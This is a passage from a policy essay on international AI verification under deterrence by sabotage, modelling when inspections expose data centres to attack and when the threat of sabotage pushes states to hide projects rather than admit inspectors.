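Any record that helps a rival check on an AI project may also help the rival plan an attack. Disclosing the address of a large data centre reveals little, since satellites can find it anyway. Inspectors could reveal more, such as which site trains the most advanced model and how its power and cooling work.

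Suppose a state has ten large data centres and trains its best model in one of them. A rival that can destroy three, chosen at random, has a 30 per cent chance of hitting the right one. In the earlier bombing example, a successful attack halved the danger, so this random attack would reduce it by 15 per cent on average. The threshold for attacking would be 60/(0.15 × 200), or 200 per cent, so the attack would never be worthwhile. If the rival can identify the site from inspection records, the threshold drops to 60 per cent.

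Those records might also show that the project is harmless. The rival could then lower its estimate of the danger to 5 per cent and have no reason to attack. But it would still know which site to hit if the owner later trained something more powerful there.

Verdict-only inspections would reduce this problem, and location checks could report a general area instead of an address. Other safeguards would make it worse. Under the draft treaty, the body in charge could remotely disable chips if it could not verify their owner's compliance. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that gives someone else this power. MAIM also depends on some exposure, and a government that fears an unprovoked attack will want to avoid that.

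### Whether a threat brings inspectors in or drives projects into hiding

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. An owner with a harmless project can admit inspectors and avoid an attack based on a misunderstanding.

The threat could also encourage secrecy. AI Frontiers expects a state that fears sabotage to hide its progress and spread false information. A government that expected its rivals to bomb any project they could find might even consider a very expensive underwater site reasonable.

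An owner's choice between admitting inspectors and hiding its project depends on whether passing an inspection makes the project safer. Suppose an open project faces a 5 per cent chance of sabotage because inspectors sometimes make mistakes. A hidden project has a 30 per cent chance of discovery, and the rival would sabotage 90 per cent of those it discovered, so the risk is 27 per cent. The owner should let the inspectors in. But if the rival also attacks projects that obey the rules and seem too advanced, raising the risk for an open project to 40 per cent, the owner is safer hiding the project.

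A threat is most likely to encourage hiding if it is made before inspections are agreed, because an owner whose project is harmless has no recognised way to prove it. Barnett and Scher propose early agreements against secret projects, such as a ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines. They think a secret data centre would become much less likely if the major powers soon started tracking every AI chip. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on rapid advances in AI. Secure chip meters may not be widespread until the 2030s, so any earlier agreement would have to rely mostly on chip records, human inspectors and whistleblowers.
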